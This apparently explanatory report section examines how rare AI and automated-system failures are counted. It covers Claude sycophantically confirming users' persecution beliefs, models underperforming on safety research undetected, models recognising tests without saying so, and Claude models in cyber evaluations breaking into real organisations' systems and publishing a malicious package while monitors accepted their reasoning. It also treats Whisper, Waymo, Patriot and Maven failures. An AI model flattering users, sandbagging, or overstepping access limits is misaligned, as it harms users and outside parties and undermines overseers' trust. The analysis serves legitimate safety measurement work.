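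OpenAI's later measurements of GPT-5.4, described in the previous section, do count the model's own failures in real use.

### Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues measured users' distress and the model's behaviour separately. They sampled ordinary users' conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025 and looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": Claude might distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement with its own, or make important personal decisions for them. They also rated conditions that could make such harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability.

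| What the judge looked for | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The last column is based on the researchers' illustrative figure of 100 million chatbot conversations a day, not a count of Claude's traffic.

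A severe rating for distorted beliefs depends mainly on what the model does, such as confirming a delusion or making up information. In some conversations with this rating, Claude told users they were right about being watched or persecuted, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Such flattery was a more common cause than invented facts.

Severe ratings for moral judgement and personal decisions depend more on how much users delegate to the model. These ratings are harder to count as model failures because some people may want that much help.

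The rates also vary by subject. The judge found moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of conversations, so if people used Claude less for programming, the overall rate would rise even if the model behaved as before.

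Because the sample is large, the margin of error from chance is only about 6% of the 0.076% rate. Mistakes by the judge, Opus 4.5, could matter far more. If it wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to just 1% of the conversations that passed the filter, it would flag about 1,100 conversations, nearly as many as the roughly 1,140 that the published rate corresponds to.

Across all categories, the judge's ratings of 50 conversations matched human ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one severity level 96% of the time. This shows that the judge is useful, but the sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even if the judge had made no mistakes on the 50 conversations, its true error rate could be as high as 6%.

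The researchers used Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues developed to analyse millions of conversations without people reading them. Models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones. Privacy protection of this kind makes it harder to check a very low rate. The best remedy would have been to have people read the flagged conversations, but the study's privacy rules prevented it.

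Other errors make the rates too low. The small model's filter removed nearly 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. If it removed severe cases of distorted beliefs at the same rate, correcting for this would raise the 0.076% rate to about 0.086%. Users who regret following the AI's advice may also never return to the conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, though this depends on the judge producing few false alarms.

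### What monitors miss

A low alarm rate is reassuring only if the monitor is good at finding failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that checked agents handling real transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present and flagged nothing in one set of conversations.

If a monitor catches a fifth of failures and flags none in a million decisions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 failures per million, compared with 3 for a monitor that catches every failure. The higher bound still assumes that the monitor has some chance of catching each failure. More traffic won't reveal kinds of failure that the monitor can't detect.

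A monitor can also stop working properly without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected the company's assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. A provider could reduce this danger by regularly sending known failures through its monitors. If a monitor that normally catches 99 out of 100 suddenly catches none, the provider will know the same day.

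Anthropic's report also raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, from "very low" to "low". The company considered its safeguards likely to limit the harm from misalignment it already knew about, but only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this assessment in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

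Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR read the internal report but didn't test the monitors, so its review doesn't give a miss rate. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

Deliberately poor work can be particularly hard to detect because it may look like an honest mistake. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had missed most cases in which a model did worse work on safety research without saying so.

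### Monitors that read internal activity

Most monitors read what a model writes, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model that reasons without writing is harder to monitor this way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI saw a similar change in GPT-6 Astra.

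An alternative is to monitor a model's internal activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to translate activations into text. The method trains two copies of the model. The first learns to describe a set of activations in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to contain useful information about the original activations.

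A description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true or easy to understand. The training doesn't directly reward either quality, though the descriptions became more informative as it progressed. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its written output didn't mention this. A monitor that read only the output would have missed these cases.

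Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on models in use are now based on tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. They also have the same problem with false alarms as other monitors. If a monitor based on them wrongly flagged one harmless decision in 1,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day in the example above. For now, these tools may be most useful as a second check on decisions already flagged by a monitor that needs less computing power, or on a random sample of those it has passed.

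## Case reports from civilian use

Some failures come to light only after they have affected somebody outside the system. A report of such a case can prove that a failure is possible, and often reveals its cause, but a number of cases is not an error rate. If a system makes n decisions with an error rate of p, and people notice a share d of the failures, the number of known failures, k, will be about

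k = n × p × d

Ten known failures in a million decisions imply an error rate of one in 100,000 if people noticed every failure, but one in 1,000 if they noticed only one in 100. Calculating the error rate, p, therefore requires both the number of decisions and the share of failures that people noticed.

Speech transcription, AI agents and driverless cars each provide a well-documented case. The important facts in each are what failed, how many decisions the system made, how many failures were found, who found them and when, and which earlier test could have revealed them.

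### Invented text in transcripts

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Some companies have built tools on it that write up doctors' appointments. Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 audio clips through Whisper, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these additions harmful because they perpetuated violence, made inaccurate associations or implied false authority. In a medical record, an inaccurate association might be an illness that the patient never mentioned.

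These percentages correspond to about 130 clips with invented text. In about 50 of those, or one in 260 of all clips, the invented text was harmful. An appointment can contain many clips. If each appointment contained 20, and each clip had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 18% of appointments would have at least one invention.

The 1% rate may not apply to hospitals, though. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses or little speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). A clinic for stroke patients could therefore have a higher rate than one whose patients speak fluently. To estimate its rate, a hospital would have to check a random sample of its transcripts against the audio.

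Koenecke and colleagues could find the invented text because they had the recordings. A doctor who reads only the transcript has to rely on memory. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most invented text in transcripts of speech. That seems plausible for a stray remark about subtitles, but less so for a drug the patient could well have been taking.

This failure was common enough for an ordinary test to find. At a rate of 1%, a random sample of 300 clips has a 95% chance of including at least one clip with invented text. But the usual accuracy score, word error rate, hides the failure. It counts the words that differ from a correct transcript, so an invented ten-word sentence counts no more than ten trivial slips. It also can't be calculated for a silent recording, because the correct transcript has no words.

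The 1% describes versions of Whisper from 2024 or earlier. Much of the later research uses recordings without any speech, where every word in the transcript is an invention and nobody has to judge which words are real. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) took this approach and compiled a list of Whisper's most common inventions, which software can then look for and delete. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reduced the inventions by adjusting Whisper's internal activations, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer systems on files that contained only noise:

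| Test | System | Recordings without speech that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study of non-speech audio | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | The same model, adjusted | 27.3% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Four other recent systems | 25.2% to 35.5% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | The paper's own model | 4.5% |

The first two results are for the same model, so the choice of recordings can double the rate. These results aren't a reason to revise the 1% figure, because most clips in real use contain speech. But silence could still account for many cases of invented text. If 2.5% of a hospital's clips had no speech and 40% of those produced invented text, they would account for invented text in 1% of all transcripts.

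The failure may also have spread to other systems, because developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on transcripts that Whisper had written. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that a defect in Whisper is therefore not confined to that model. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

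In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same company.

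The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew about the connection.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

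The first search found six runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500, and the second found seven in 481 million, or one in 69 million. The first covered tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, while the second included training records and many tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The most relevant total would be the number of runs in which a model had internet access, had instructions saying it didn't, and couldn't finish its task by permitted means, but neither search counted only those runs.

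The seven runs aren't independent either. Four were attempts at one test, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. All seven used environments from the same outside company, so they are better evidence of one or two shared causes than of seven separate failures. Counting decisions instead of runs would give a much lower rate, because the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and at least one contained over 1,800 actions.

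It is also uncertain how many incidents the wider search missed. It found all four known incidents, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. A better estimate would require many more known incidents, perhaps planted ones.

### Who noticed the break-ins

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and was discovered about seven months later. The earliest of the other three happened in April, and Anthropic found it in late July, one day after starting its search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

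In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository during a test. The repository's security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. The removal limited the damage but didn't lead anyone back to the test.

Other signs had appeared in the January incident, when the model tried to abandon its task after it could no longer reach its target, and tried to abandon it seven more times later in the run. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the network connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

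Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with conflicting signs of whether it was real and no permitted way to succeed. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise of this kind and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time.

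The failure was therefore rare mainly because the situation was rare. A few test runs that recreated the situation would have revealed the failure that millions of other runs missed. The 82% figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the model running the exercise was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice. The tested models may also have recognised that the exercise was artificial.

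Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was too simple. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models' written reasoning referred to the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real, the model kept taking harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that the company had relied too heavily on the model's own account.

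Anthropic tested new monitors on the first three incidents. One, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Other safeguards would have blocked all three incidents, but Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they would raise too many alarms.

### A false tip to the police

Other unintended actions were less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

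Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

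The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also removed the most likely way for anyone to notice the failure. If the tip had reached a detective, the police might have traced it and complained within days. Counting only the cases that cause harm or complaints would leave out failures like this one, even though the next false submission might get past the filter.

The Associated Press's account doesn't give the number of web pages Claude visited, so the rate of false tips is unknown. One in 10,000 visits would be a very different problem from one in ten million. Other false tips may also have gone unnoticed.

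Anthropic could have tested for this behaviour safely on a copy of a website whose form did not send submissions to anyone. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents similar incidents during those tests, but it makes realistic copies more important, because customers' agents will still use real websites.

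### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have much better exposure data. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
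| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo adjusts the crash figures for human drivers to reflect where its cars drive. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report all of them to the police.

Crashes with a serious injury or death are the rarest outcome, and their rate is the least certain. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths and an unchanging system, and Waymo has updated its software many times.

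An independent study also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but it ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers classified crashes by reading the descriptions. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on the study, calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

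### A systematic failure around school buses

School buses in the US flash red lights and extend a stop arm to show that they are picking up or dropping off children, and drivers generally have to stop for them. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past while the signals were still active.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains the cause. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and should move on. An estimated 100% of the 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, whereas a human driver with the same bad habit would affect only one car.

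Waymo linked 12 police citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. The new software was in wide use from mid-September, and the last car received a correction on 17 November. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the cars' mileage at about two million a week, so they drove about 18 million miles in those nine weeks and received about one citation per 1.5 million miles.

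A rate per mile is misleading here, because the failure can happen only when a car meets a stopped school bus. The true error rate per encounter depends on how often that happens, which the recall report doesn't state. Three assumptions give very different results:

| If a car meets a stopped school bus once in | Encounters in 18 million miles | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 18,000 | 1 in 1,500 encounters |
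| 10,000 miles | 1,800 | 1 in 150 encounters |
| 100,000 miles | 180 | 1 in 15 encounters |

The failure rate was higher than the citation rate in every case, because police don't catch every violation. The first event Waymo identified, for example, didn't lead to a citation.

These events didn't affect Waymo's low crash rate, because passing a stopped bus doesn't count as a crash. Even if some passes had injured children, the rate would hardly have changed. Suppose the cars passed 100 school buses in those 18 million miles, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a child each time. The expected number of injuries would be 0.1, compared with about 12 injury crashes from all causes over the same distance. The injury rate would rise by less than 1%, even though every car in the fleet would be breaking a rule that protects children. Most likely, no child would be hurt before Waymo fixed the software.

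### Different counts of the same failure

The number of known violations depends on who counted them and how:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations linked to the defect | 12 |
| Austin school district | Documented violations | 19 |
| Atlanta schools | Violations since May 2025 | 9 |
| NHTSA, in 2026 | Citations from the Austin district | 8 |

The Atlanta figure comes from Education Week (2026), though Reuters reported six. The Atlanta count starts before the software release that Waymo blamed, so some of those violations may have had another cause. The other Austin figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which notes that the regulator keeps its total confidential.

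Cameras probably revealed many of the known cases. At least one of the Austin buses had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. A district without such cameras would probably document fewer violations, even if Waymo's cars behaved the same way there.

People noticed this failure sooner than they noticed the break-ins. Waymo's own monitoring identified an event on 22 September, about a week after the software came into wide use. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The regulator considered earlier incidents likely, based on its contact with Waymo and the distance the cars had driven. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, but the last car didn't receive the correction until eight weeks after the first known event.

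Road testing alone would have found the problem slowly. At one citation per 1.5 million miles, a trial on 1% of the fleet would take more than four years to reach a 95% chance of producing a citation. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses would have been much faster. Because the behaviour appeared only with the new software, Waymo could have run the old and new versions on the same recordings and looked for cars that moved off too soon.

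### Whether the correction worked

The Austin school district complained that violations continued after Waymo assured it that updates were in place. One car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road, according to a statement in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to decide whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

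The regulator's finding that a majority of the incidents came after the correction shows that the problem continued, but the correction may still have lowered the rate per mile. The cars drove roughly 130 million miles between the correction and the end of June 2026, about seven times as many as with the faulty release. If all the earlier incidents came from the faulty release and the count stops in June, the rate fell almost fivefold if 60% of the incidents came after the correction, and rose by a quarter if 90% did.

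Some later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A software change that made cars wait longer by default might not have prevented this, because the remote worker, who was meant to prevent errors, gave the wrong answer.

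The number of violations alone doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The comparison also requires the number of times each encountered a stopped bus, and cameras that detect violations by both equally well.

Rare situations other than encounters with school buses have also caused recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but might not stop. Another NHTSA notice covers cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Each situation makes up a tiny share of all miles driven, so a separate error rate for each would be far more informative than the average.

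### Estimating what nobody noticed

Two independent lists of failures can show roughly how many are missing from both. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 12 violations, bus cameras find 10, and six appear on both lists. The company found six of the 10 on the camera list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all violations, there were about 20 in total, so about four appear on neither list.

This method requires matching individual events, so totals such as Austin's 19 violations and Waymo's 12 citations aren't enough. It also underestimates the total if the same failures are easy for both sources to find. If Waymo learned of most violations from the bus cameras, the two lists would overlap almost completely, and the method would wrongly estimate that hardly any were missing.

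Recent periods look safer than they were because failures take time to discover. In July 2026, Anthropic's records showed no break-ins before April, but a month later they included one from January. If failures take three months on average to discover, most of those from the past month will still be missing from the count. A fall in the latest figures may therefore disappear as more reports arrive. The fairest comparison is between periods that investigators have had equally long to examine.

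## Case reports from military use

Military failures are harder to count than civilian ones because armed forces keep many of their records secret and outsiders can rarely inspect strike sites. The best-documented case dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot batteries, which track incoming missiles by radar and fire interceptors at them, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

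Patriot's software follows rules that engineers wrote, not patterns learned from data. But it classifies objects in the sky and can start an attack on them, so its errors add up the same way as those of newer systems.

### Two shootdowns in millions of observations

The Patriot batteries did their main job well. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, they fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and stopped eight and probably the ninth.

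Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights near some 60 Patriot units. The board pointed out that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low probability of failure could lead to a shootdown. Its public summary doesn't include the calculation, but it is easy to rebuild. If every unit observed every flight once, the number of observations was

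41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million

With an error rate of one in a million per observation, the expected number of shootdowns is about 2.5, and the chance of at least one is 91%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 48 million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take 144 million observations without an error, or about 58 wars of this size.

The 2.46 million is only a rough figure. No unit was within range of every flight, but a unit that followed an aircraft for several minutes could classify it many times. The choice of denominator matters much more:

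| Exposure | Number | Shootdowns of friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements (attacks on a target) | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Flights × Patriot units | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.23 million |

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that Army investigators called the 18% rate in the first row unacceptable, and also that the two shootdowns were a tiny share of those that could have happened. Both descriptions are correct. The last row shows how rarely the whole system made a fatal mistake about a friendly aircraft. The first row matters more to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm, because almost one engagement in five was against a friendly aircraft.

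The rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The monitors described earlier have the same false-alarm problem, but here a false alarm can launch a missile at a friendly aircraft. To keep friendly aircraft to 1% of its engagements, Patriot could have shot down no more than one in about 450,000 friendly flights.

Two events are also too few for a precise rate. Accounting only for chance, the rate in the last row could be anywhere from one in 340,000 to one in 10 million. The rate covers only shootdowns, not all misclassifications. The day after the first shootdown, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar. Nobody died. The board's public summary doesn't give the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified without firing.

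### Safeguards that depended on one another

The first aircraft was a British Tornado with a crew of two, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March (Scharre dates the loss to 24 March). The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened.

Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Engineers had based the criteria for recognising these weapons on missile models from around the world, so the criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

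The Tornado should have identified itself with its *identification friend or foe* (IFF) device, which military aircraft carry to answer a coded radio signal. The device passed a check on the ground, but it had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit display didn't show. Patriot could also have queried the aircraft for a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded those codes into this battery.

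The battery crew then had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They followed their rules of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

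Scharre describes this as the failure of three independent systems: automatic classification, IFF and the human operator. The British account suggests that they were not independent, because one broken device weakened all three. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying an object as a missile, and the crew's main evidence was the software's classification.

As with the backup programs described earlier, a shared cause makes joint failures far more common. If each safeguard failed independently once in 100 times, all three would fail together once in a million times. But if the IFF device still went silent once in 100 times, the software misclassified the aircraft in one in ten of those cases, and the crew accepted nine in ten of those misclassifications, all three would fail together 900 times as often.

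The average rate also understates the danger to an aircraft whose IFF device had failed. If one in 1,000 of the 2.46 million observations involved such an aircraft, then one in 2,460 of those ended in a shootdown. Testers could have recreated this situation by flying an aircraft with its IFF switched off towards a battery, while keeping its crew safe from live missiles.

Training had already revealed these problems, so the Army didn't need a new test to find them. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot crews had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, recalls writing a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automatic operation. He says one of the Army's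 investigators told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### A second check that launched a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless somebody stops it, but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until a person returned a launcher to "ready".

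On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Electromagnetic interference between radars had probably created the false signal. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers readied, intending only to prepare for a decision. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order acted as a command to fire. The interceptor's own sensor probably locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 instead of the reported missile. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

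The new safeguard put an officer between the software and the launch, but the officer didn't know what the action would do. Hawley says the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board's experts called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training, but Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system at all. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but according to Hawley, the same kind of errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

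Removing people would not have solved the problem either. Scharre argues that although the crews made mistakes, they could halt the system once they saw that something was wrong. The conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred, and a Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. He adds that every copy of a program may make the same mistake, as Waymo's cars later did.

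A stricter check may also let a real missile through, because ballistic missiles leave a crew very little time to become certain. After the second shootdown, the Air Force no longer let the batteries fire without its permission. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### How Maven selected targets in Iran

The software used in 2003 classified objects in flight, but in the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, software helped to decide where to attack. The main program was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and lets military staff plan a strike in one place. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

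Maven also gave staff access to Anthropic's Claude. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. According to Pentagon figures, the whole campaign included 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

Accounts differ on what the software did. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. The difference may be partly in wording, since a place of interest can become a target once an officer approves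 it.

The two totals also measure different things, since the 1,000 are targets on a list and the 13,000 are strikes. Planners may reject a target, and one target may need several strikes. Neither figure is the number of recommendations Maven made, which is the exposure needed to calculate its error rate.

Kane and Chaudhry say the pace of the attack was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the same error rate would produce more than twice as many wrong targets a day. To keep the daily number constant, planners would have to cut the error rate by more than half while working faster.

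Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures don't fill the gap, because they measure how well a version at least two years older than the one used in Iran recognised objects in images. They don't imply that 40% of Maven's recommended targets were wrong. They also don't measure whether it can tell if the people inside a correctly recognised building are soldiers or schoolchildren.

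### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

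Other counts are higher or less exact, so the number of victims remains uncertain even though investigators have studied the strike closely. In March, Amnesty International (2026) put the deaths at 168. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base's compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between them at some point between 2013 and 2016. Amnesty found that the attack struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, so the school was not hit by missiles that had missed the base.

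The most likely explanation is an old record. In March, Ali and Stewart, in *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated targeting data*, reported for Reuters that outdated data might be the cause, citing two people familiar with the matter. Later accounts filled in the steps:

1. US intelligence classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility.
2. The building became a school, with its own entrance and a wall between it and the base.
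3. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and flagged them.
4. The correction did not reach the people choosing targets, because the military's systems did not share it.
5. In 2026, military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day.
6. Staff approved the target, and US forces attacked it.

The third and fourth steps come from a Los Angeles Times report, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. The fifth comes from Bloomberg's investigation, which cites people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg found some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site beforehand.

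This failure was rare because few military sites become schools, but an error was likely at any site that did. Once the record was wrong and the correction was in another system, every planner who relied on the record would get the same wrong answer, no matter how many times they searched.

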